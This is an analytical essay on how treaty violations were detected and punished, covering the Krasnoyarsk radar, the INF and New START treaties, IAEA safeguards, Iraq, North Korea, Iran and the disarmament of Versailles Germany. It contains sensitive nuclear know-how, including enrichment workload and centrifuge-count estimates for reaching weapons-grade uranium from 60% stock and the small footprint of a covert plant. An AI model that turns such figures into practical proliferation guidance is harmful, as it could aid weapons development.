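The Soviet Union began building the radar near Krasnoyarsk around 1979, and the United States first spotted it in 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The newspaper's *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) reported that it was expected to start operating in 1987. The United States therefore found the radar about four years after construction began and about four years before it was expected to be of any use, which was in time by Nitze's standard.

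The Reagan administration judged the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and called it a violation outright in 1985. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, explains that its real purpose was early warning. The treaty would have allowed a site in the far north, such as Norilsk, but building there would have been extremely difficult, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that a secret 1986 CIA report had correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reason for its location. The Soviet Union had broken an important rule to save money, but Hafemeister does not regard the violation as militarily significant.

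Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* describes the argument at a White House meeting in July 1988. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed the declaration because the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon and the CIA replied that the Soviets could soon equip the empty buildings and should not benefit from breaking the rules.

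Delay became a reason not to declare a material breach. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* lists the arguments against a declaration, and the first is that four years had passed since the discovery. Reagan kept the option open until the end of his presidency. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding.

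The United States also applied pressure by withholding a treaty that the Soviet leadership wanted. In August 1988 it announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled the radar, and in December Reagan told Congress that this included START. Withholding the treaty hurt the Soviets without requiring the United States to give up the ABM Treaty or build anything.

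By then the Soviets had been looking for a way to resolve the dispute without dismantling the site for more than a year. In internal papers that Hoffman published, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, acknowledged the violation in December 1986. In September 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit and photograph the site, and in October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halt construction for one year. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling.

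A month later six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on the next steps, translated in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested halting work for more than a year if the United States took similar measures at its disputed radar site in Britain and agreed to talks about its own radars. As a last resort, they were willing to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviet government made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, and in the autumn it proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The Americans rejected each of these bargains.

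In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. Shevardnadze admitted the violation before the Soviet parliament on 23 October, and dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The enforcement gap was about six years if it ended with the promise, or nearly seven if it ended with the demolition. The radar never operated, so the delay harmed the United States less than its length suggests.

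Nitze and Timbie had proposed that the dismantling be enough to eliminate the early-warning capability at Krasnoyarsk and to make rebuilding a forbidden radar there take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. They wanted the Soviets to demolish both antennas and the buildings that held them, but the power supply could stay. This remedy was restorative in the sense used earlier, and its success would be measured by breakout time. The Soviet Union lost what it had spent on the radar and had to pay for the demolition, but the United States demanded no compensation.

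### Did American pressure cause the dismantling?

There is good evidence that the American position mattered. Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar had made Washington wary of signing further agreements, and that removing it opened the way to a treaty on strategic arms. He was answering critics who thought he had neglected Soviet interests, so he had a reason to stress the benefits of removing it. But the timing supports his account. Soviet officials knew by the end of 1986 that they were in the wrong, yet they bargained for almost three more years and gave up the radar only after the Bush administration had also refused to offer anything in return. An article in Asia Times credits American persistence with the result.

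The political change in Moscow was at least as important. American complaints achieved little before Gorbachev took power. The United States even gave up its restraint under two other treaties, SALT I and SALT II, after concluding in May 1986 that the Soviet Union had made no real progress on compliance, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Construction at Krasnoyarsk continued for more than a year after that. Refusing to sign START could influence only a leadership that wanted the treaty, and Krepon writes that Gorbachev wanted and needed it.

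Gorbachev's policy of openness also made it easier to admit the truth about the radar. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole story, but Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum on how to trade the radar for concessions.

Pressure and political change were probably both necessary. Soviet leaders could have finished the radar if they had not cared about START, and even leaders who wanted the treaty might have kept the building if Washington had signed anyway. A single case is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

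### The 9M729 missile

A later violation, of the INF Treaty, ended very differently. The treaty's inspections, including the monitoring at Votkinsk, had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Flight tests were part of the evidence, as Nitze had expected. According to Krepon, Russian officials replied that the missile could not reach the banned ranges and that the dispute was a technical matter.

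Neither Barack Obama's administration nor Donald Trump's accepted this explanation. Washington and Moscow discussed the missile for years without a settlement, and Russia deployed it. In February 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, and Moscow followed. The treaty ended that August, more than five years after the public accusation, and Russia kept the missile.

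When Russia was caught, it mainly lost the treaty's protection against American missiles of the same kind. That loss would have mattered to a government that valued the treaty, but Krepon suspects that Russia's leaders did not. The Soviet General Staff had resented the treaty from the beginning, partly because it eliminated the SS-20s in Asia, which had served against China and American bases. Krepon guesses that the General Staff's Russian successors wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded and that Vladimir Putin agreed. Trump's withdrawal also let Russia share the blame for the treaty's collapse with the United States.

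Krepon calls this assessment speculative, but it shows a weakness in relying on the loss of an agreement as the penalty. The repeated game in the previous section is based on the assumption that both sides do better under mutual compliance (*R*) than after a collapse (*P*). If Russia preferred having no treaty, its *P* was higher than its *R*, and the threat to end the agreement could not deter it, however quickly its violations were detected. Withdrawal still benefited the United States, which could again build such missiles.

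Washington also had less to withhold than in 1988. Gorbachev was still waiting for START then, whereas Putin already had New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range weapons. In 2021, two years after the INF Treaty ended, the two countries extended New START for five years.

### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russian participation and said Russia could not allow American inspectors at its nuclear sites.

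Putin announced the suspension of New START himself, so the United States did not have to detect it. Russia also stopped exchanging data about its forces, and in 2023 the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. These countermeasures denied Russia the same kind of information but did not restore inspections. A stronger response, such as deploying more warheads, would have destroyed the limits that the United States still wanted Russia to observe.

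Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that both governments said they were still keeping to those limits. Satellite images could still show how many silos and bombers each side had, but not how many warheads were inside a missile. The limits may have held because neither side saw an advantage in exceeding them while the other could do the same. But without inspections it is hard to know how closely Russia complied, and Trump later complained that the treaty was being "grossly violated".

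The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refused to take part. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need to start talks quickly. But half a year later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

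On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), noted that the statement also set no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

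## What followed violations found by nuclear inspectors?

The American and Soviet governments each judged the other's compliance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gives much of this work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, known as *safeguards*, include inspections, measurements, cameras and seals. The IAEA has almost no power to punish a violator, so its findings have consequences only if governments act on them.

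### Inspections timed by breakout

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7%. A government can make a bomb much sooner with plutonium metal diverted from a laboratory than with diverted ordinary reactor fuel, so inspectors have less time to notice that the metal is missing.

The IAEA quantified this idea. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long the country would take to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* combined these two measures with goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

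| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in fresh compounds or mixtures | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

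The conversion times assume that the government already has secret workshops, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Conversion is therefore the last stage of the breakout time, apart from transport and final assembly. The IAEA allowed itself longer to detect a diversion in countries where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

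Inspectors could not expect to catch every diversion. When the IAEA checked a country's accounts of its nuclear material, it aimed for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the level of assurance it wanted. At 20%, by the earlier penalty calculation, a violator that loses its gain when caught would also need to expect a penalty of four times that gain to be deterred.

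The 2022 edition keeps the quantities and conversion times, but the IAEA now plans inspections around each country's possible routes to a bomb. The edition still describes safeguards as deterring governments "through the risk of early detection", which does not answer Iklé's question of what follows detection.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the IAEA's safeguards could not give timely warning for the most dangerous materials. He estimated that in 1945 American scientists took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb, so a conversion time of 7–10 days is realistic, which is shorter than the one-month detection goal. Even a warning within days would come too late for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report and get it through the Board of Governors to the UN Security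 Council. Cochran added that inspectors visited less often than the goals required, because the IAEA was short of money and member countries resisted.

In Gan's inequality, a detection lag of a month already exceeds a breakout time of ten days, even before counting the time needed to respond. The system has a better chance with low-enriched uranium, where a violator may need most of a year. But the goals apply to material that inspectors know about. Cochran cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would occupy only about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts, which makes a secret plant hard to find.

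American officials had foreseen part of this problem in a 1946 report that led to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. They warned that inspections alone would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

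Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the violator to correct the violation and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also stop IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied through it, and IAEA members can suspend the violator's rights in the organisation. None of this would do much harm to a government that makes its own nuclear material.

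The IAEA's Board can report a country even if inspectors have not found a bomb. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the standard agreement covers diversion for "purposes unknown" as well as for weapons, and that the Board may report a country when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. Carlson thinks the Board still needs enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not before finding that it occurred. He adds that the members have never agreed on a definition of "non-compliance", which gives the Board some freedom to decide whether a violation is serious enough to report.

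This freedom also lets the Board delay. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting to the Security Council, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take its last three steps together or one after another. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) says the Board should take full responsibility for these judgments.

Only the UN Security Council can authorise force or order every UN member to impose sanctions. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. A violator that one of them protects can reasonably expect to escape new UN sanctions.

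By 2022 the Board had reported six countries: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq, North Korea and Iran were the most difficult cases for the system.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation begins | Early 1980s | May 1992 | Mid-1980s |
| Evidence emerges | Mid-1991 | 1992 | August 2002 |
| Board finds non-compliance | July 1991 | April 1993 | September 2005 |
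| First major response | April 1991: compulsory disarmament | October 1994: freeze in return for aid | December 2006: UN sanctions |

### Iraq

In the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak research reactor, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors continued to visit the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel, which matched Iraq's records, but did not see the enrichment work in other buildings there or at undeclared sites.

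After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel under safeguards and build one bomb. The timeliness goals were meant to help inspectors catch this kind of diversion. American-led air attacks interrupted the work in January 1991, so it is unclear whether inspectors would have noticed in time.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors destroy what they found. The sanctions imposed over Kuwait would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, with help from a new body, the UN Special Commission.

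Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July, and the IAEA Board found the country in non-compliance the same month. Over the next few years the inspectors demolished buildings and equipment, and the IAEA had removed the last highly enriched uranium by early 1994.

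The main failure in Iraq was slow detection, which lagged the violations by about nine years. Once inspectors found the evidence, they could act almost at once because the UN Security Council had already given them the authority. The circumstances were unusual, since Iraq had just lost a war, its economy was under sanctions, and the Council's permanent members had agreed on the terms. Roberts believes that existing arms control treaties were essential to creating the will for such harsh terms. They may have helped, but the invasion of Kuwait is a more obvious reason for the coalition's unity, and nobody had proposed comparable measures against Iraq's nuclear programme before the invasion.

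The IAEA failed to detect the programme partly because of how it used its powers. Carlson argues that a country's safeguards agreement covers all its nuclear material, declared or not, and that the IAEA has a duty to investigate undeclared material. In practice, inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, said the aftermath of the Gulf War had highlighted the limits of the system.

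The IAEA changed several rules in response. From 1992 the Board asked countries to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. Previously they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors also began swabbing surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Marvin Miller, whose review of centrifuge plants Cochran quotes, judged that this sampling had become a significant deterrent to secretly producing highly enriched uranium inside declared plants.

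The opposite problem later arose in Iraq, where governments responded to a nuclear programme that no longer existed. By 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material. But Iraq's record of concealment made its denials hard to believe, and inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991, which meant that sanctions and inspections had achieved nuclear disarmament without convincing the governments that invaded.

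### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. That May, it declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples and found that the declaration could not be true.

The inspectors used radioactive decay to work out when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the existing americium, and more then builds up at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. North Korea's samples indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that the country had presented with it. North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

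The detection lag was only a few months, counting from North Korea's false declaration. North Korea had separated some of the plutonium two or three years earlier, when the IAEA did not yet have access.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a *special inspection*, one outside the normal schedule, of two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board gave it another month and deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged the Board to report the country to the Security Council. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board then found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Council on 1 April.

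The Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained even on that resolution. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June but continued to restrict inspections. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The used fuel contained roughly 25 kg of plutonium, or three significant quantities. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed a very large number of people in South Korea.

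The United States and North Korea avoided war with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring and promised to eventually dismantle the facilities. In return, it would receive two power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It did not have to resolve the questions about its earlier plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. The response to the violation was mainly a reward for stopping further production.

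Threats may still have had an effect. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving the North Korean leadership. The Security Council had imposed none over the nuclear programme, so any effect of UN sanctions came from the prospect of them. The freeze then held for eight years, during which Yongbyon produced no new plutonium. But North Korea kept whatever plutonium it had already separated and began a secret effort to enrich uranium.

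The arrangement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment effort in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days later, 14 years after inspectors had noticed the discrepancies.

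The response to North Korea's violations was the weakest part of enforcement. Governments had good evidence in 1992 and a formal finding in 1993, but China opposed strong pressure, and the countries most exposed to a war were reluctant to risk one. Roberts adds that when a treaty has many members, most of them may have little at stake in any one violation. He observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq. Someone who thinks the Agreed Framework could have survived would put more weight on the decisions of 2002, when stopping the oil shipments also meant losing the inspectors and the freeze on plutonium. However, North Korea's secret enrichment suggests that it wanted to keep a route to the bomb open all along.

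Withdrawal gave North Korea a way out of the treaty that required no concealment. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, has proposed that the Security Council agree in advance on wider inspection rights in any country that the Board finds in non-compliance. *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea for Safeguarding the Foundations* (Goldschmidt, 2011) also called for automatic sanctions. If the Council adopted such rules before the next case, a violator's protector could not block their first use. It could still veto the rules themselves, and might do so if it thought one of its friends could become a target.

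Sanctions the Council has already adopted also depend on its members' continuing support. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions on North Korea.

### Iran before the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran did not yet have to declare Natanz because it had not accepted the IAEA's new rule on early design information. But inspectors who followed up found that Iran had been doing undeclared nuclear work for about 18 years, including small enrichment and plutonium experiments.

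The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran spent much of that period negotiating with Britain, France and Germany, and it suspended parts of its programme, including enrichment. The Council demanded another suspension in July 2006 and imposed sanctions in December, more than four years after the public revelations.

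People disagree about whether the delay was a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists as its first lesson from Iran that the IAEA must refer a case to the Council "without undue delay". Delay gave Iran time to prepare for the confrontation, and other governments learned that a violation might go years without a penalty. But Iran kept its enrichment suspended during much of the delay. When the Board referred its case, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access they had been using.

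Neither the referral nor the first sanctions stopped the programme. In 2006 Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The Security Council had passed six resolutions on the programme by 2010, and the United States and the European Union later added much heavier sanctions on Iranian oil and banks. The wider debate about penalties and compliance includes how far sanctions explain Iran's return to serious negotiations.

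### How the 2015 deal bought time

On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal limited what Iran could possess, gave inspectors more access, and suspended sanctions, with a rule for quickly restoring them. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) considered its implementation the most important test of multilateral nuclear verification in the coming years.

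American officials estimated that before the deal Iran needed two or three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that its limits would raise this to about a year. This narrow definition of breakout time excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself.

The extra time came from running fewer centrifuges, as a rough calculation shows. According to the estimate that Cochran cites, producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. Iran's first-generation centrifuges produced about 0.9 units a year each. The 5,060 that the deal allowed to enrich uranium would have needed about 13 months to do this work, compared with about three and a half months for all 19,000.

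Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium faster by starting with low-enriched uranium, because enriching natural uranium to reactor grade is more than half of the work. The deal therefore cut Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kg. At the permitted enrichment of 3.67%, that amount contained less than 8 kg of uranium-235, far below a significant quantity. Iran also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons.

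These limits made the response procedures more useful. If Iran disputed access to a suspicious site, the deal allowed at most 24 days before it had to let inspectors in. A complaint about a serious violation could then take about 35 days in the deal's own dispute process and another 30 at the Security Council. The three stages added up to 89 days, or about three months. With a breakout time of two or three months, Iran might have had the material before the procedures finished. A breakout time of a year would have left other governments about nine months to put pressure on Iran or take military action.

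Under the snapback, any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old UN sanctions then returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that decision. Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran, as they could have if the Council had been voting to impose sanctions.

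The snapback was a disproportionate response to a small violation because it restored all the old UN sanctions at once. Iran had also said that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments, so a government that used the snapback risked losing the limits and inspections it wanted to protect. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, called the deal the IAEA's greatest challenge yet in reporting non-compliance. Because the only penalty available was severe, an IAEA report could decide whether the deal survived.

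### The American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump objected that many of those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region.

Iran now faced severe American sanctions whether it complied or not, so the threat of sanctions gave it less reason to comply. It kept to the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them openly in July 2019. In 2021 it ended much of the inspectors' additional access and started enriching uranium to 60%, a level at which almost all the work of reaching 90% is complete. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one or two weeks.

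The snapback did not stop this escalation. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but nearly all other Security Council members said it had lost that right by leaving the deal. The procedure was fast on paper but needed a willing government to start it. Britain, France and Germany still had the right to do so, but they held off because they hoped to revive the deal.

Observers disagree about who was responsible for the failure. An opinion article, 19FortyFive's *Twenty years later, Iran remains in non-compliance with its nuclear nonproliferation obligations* (2023), argues that Iran accepts concessions without giving much in return. Kleine Zeitung's *IAEA bringt Iran im Atomstreit vor UNO-Sicherheitsrat* describes Iran's growing restrictions on inspectors as a reaction to Trump's withdrawal from the deal. Iran exceeded the deal's limits only after that withdrawal, which supports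 the second account as far as the limits are concerned.

A separate dispute concerns much older work in Iran. In 2018 Israeli agents took nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA used information from them to investigate sites that Iran had never declared, where inspectors found traces of uranium. According to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*, Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that the IAEA had already closed an earlier inquiry into possible military work with a "final assessment" in December 2015. The new evidence therefore concerned activities at least 15 years old, and Iran did not explain them to the inspectors' satisfaction.

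### Findings, strikes and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites. The finding did not establish that Iran had diverted material to a bomb. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) reports that the Board also declared that the IAEA's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence. But the Board did not yet report the finding to the Council. The governments behind the resolution later said, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that they had "deliberated for years" before taking this step.

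Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's vote. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the strikes were hardly a response to the vote. Israel and the United States acted outside the enforcement procedure, without authorisation from the Security Council.

The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but also ended most of the inspectors' access. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. According to a later IAEA report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

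Britain, France and Germany started the snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to use it would expire. The Security Council did not vote to keep the sanctions suspended, and they returned on 28 September. Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, told the Board on behalf of the three countries and the United States that six earlier Security Council resolutions were back in force. The last stage took 30 days, as planned, but it came more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits.

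The snapback avoided a veto, but governments still disagreed about the result. Iran's mission in Vienna said in a statement published by the Iranian news agency Mehr that the restored resolutions had no legal basis and that some permanent members of the Council also rejected them. Russia and China are among those members. A snapback can restore a legal duty to apply sanctions, but governments that dispute the duty still control their own ports, banks and companies.

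The response also made verification harder again. On 9 September 2025, while the snapback was under way, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. On 19 November 2025 the IAEA reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the Board demanded a full account of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over, which its mission blames on European confrontation. The Board's members could hardly drop the demand, because Iran's obligation to account for its material predated the agreement.

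A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board again called on Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors in, but did not refer the case to the Security Council. It did so on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that this was Iran's first referral in 20 years. Western diplomats told Kleine Zeitung that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the resolution, and the newspaper called the referral symbolic.

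Iran's ambassador argued that continuing American and Israeli attacks made inspections impossible, and Iran's mission added that the country's safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. These arguments are somewhat convincing for damaged sites, where the fighting would endanger inspectors. They are a weaker excuse for withholding information about the uranium, which Iran could provide without letting inspectors in, although it might fear that its enemies would use the information to choose targets.

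By the IAEA's last estimate before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The report does not show that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported new exchanges of fire the day before the Board met to discuss the IAEA's report.

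The main weakness in policing Iran's nuclear program has changed over time. Detection failed until 2002. Governments then took more than four years to impose sanctions, and after 2018 they could not agree on a response even though inspectors were reporting the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. Since the strikes, detection has again become the main problem, because nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is or whether it is still usable.

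A small secret plant could be enough to finish enriching the uranium to weapons grade. Producing 25 kg of 90% uranium from 60% uranium takes about 60 separative work units if the leftover uranium is still at 20%, compared with about 5,000 from natural uranium. One hundred centrifuges of the more efficient type in Cochran's example could do those 60 units in about six weeks. The strikes may have greatly lengthened the time Iran would need to start again from natural uranium, but not necessarily its shortest route to a bomb.

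## What followed violations of German disarmament and the biological and chemical weapons bans?

IAEA inspectors caught North Korea breaking the rules within months, but governments could not agree on a penalty. The victors of the First World War had a similar problem with Germany, even though their inspectors had powers that the IAEA has held only in Iraq after 1991.

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers. It banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons, and abolished the General Staff, which had planned Germany's campaigns. It also barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium, and let Allied forces occupy parts of it for up to fifteen years.

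### Inspectors who could go anywhere

Separate commissions dealt with the German army, navy and air force. The most important was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission. The treaty articles reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* allowed inspectors to go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished and demand any documents they needed. Germany had to destroy the surplus weapons itself and pay for the inspections. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspection missions by about 400 Allied officers and their staff.

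The Germans often obstructed this work. Some of the liaison officers assigned to accompany the inspectors failed to turn up, which gave factory managers an excuse to keep the gates shut. The inspectors responded by paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden weapons they helped find. Inspectors discovered 600 concealed gun barrels in one factory in Saxony.

Germany nevertheless largely disarmed. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations (payments for war damage). By August the German army was down to 100,000 men. Tanner believes the threat contributed greatly to this, and cites a 1922 newspaper count of almost six million rifles and 104,000 machine guns destroyed by Germany.

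The inspectors could not punish anyone and had to ask the Allied governments to act when they found a violation. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, point out that "control" in the commissions' names had its French meaning, which is closer to auditing than to command.

Those governments disagreed about what the violations meant. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that Germany was trying to comply but was too unstable to meet the deadlines. The French prime minister thought it was cheating. The Allies needed to give Germany more time if it was unable to comply, but apply sanctions if it was unwilling. Better inspections could not easily settle the question, because a missed deadline looks the same in both cases. The heads of the Commission's branches also disagreed about it.

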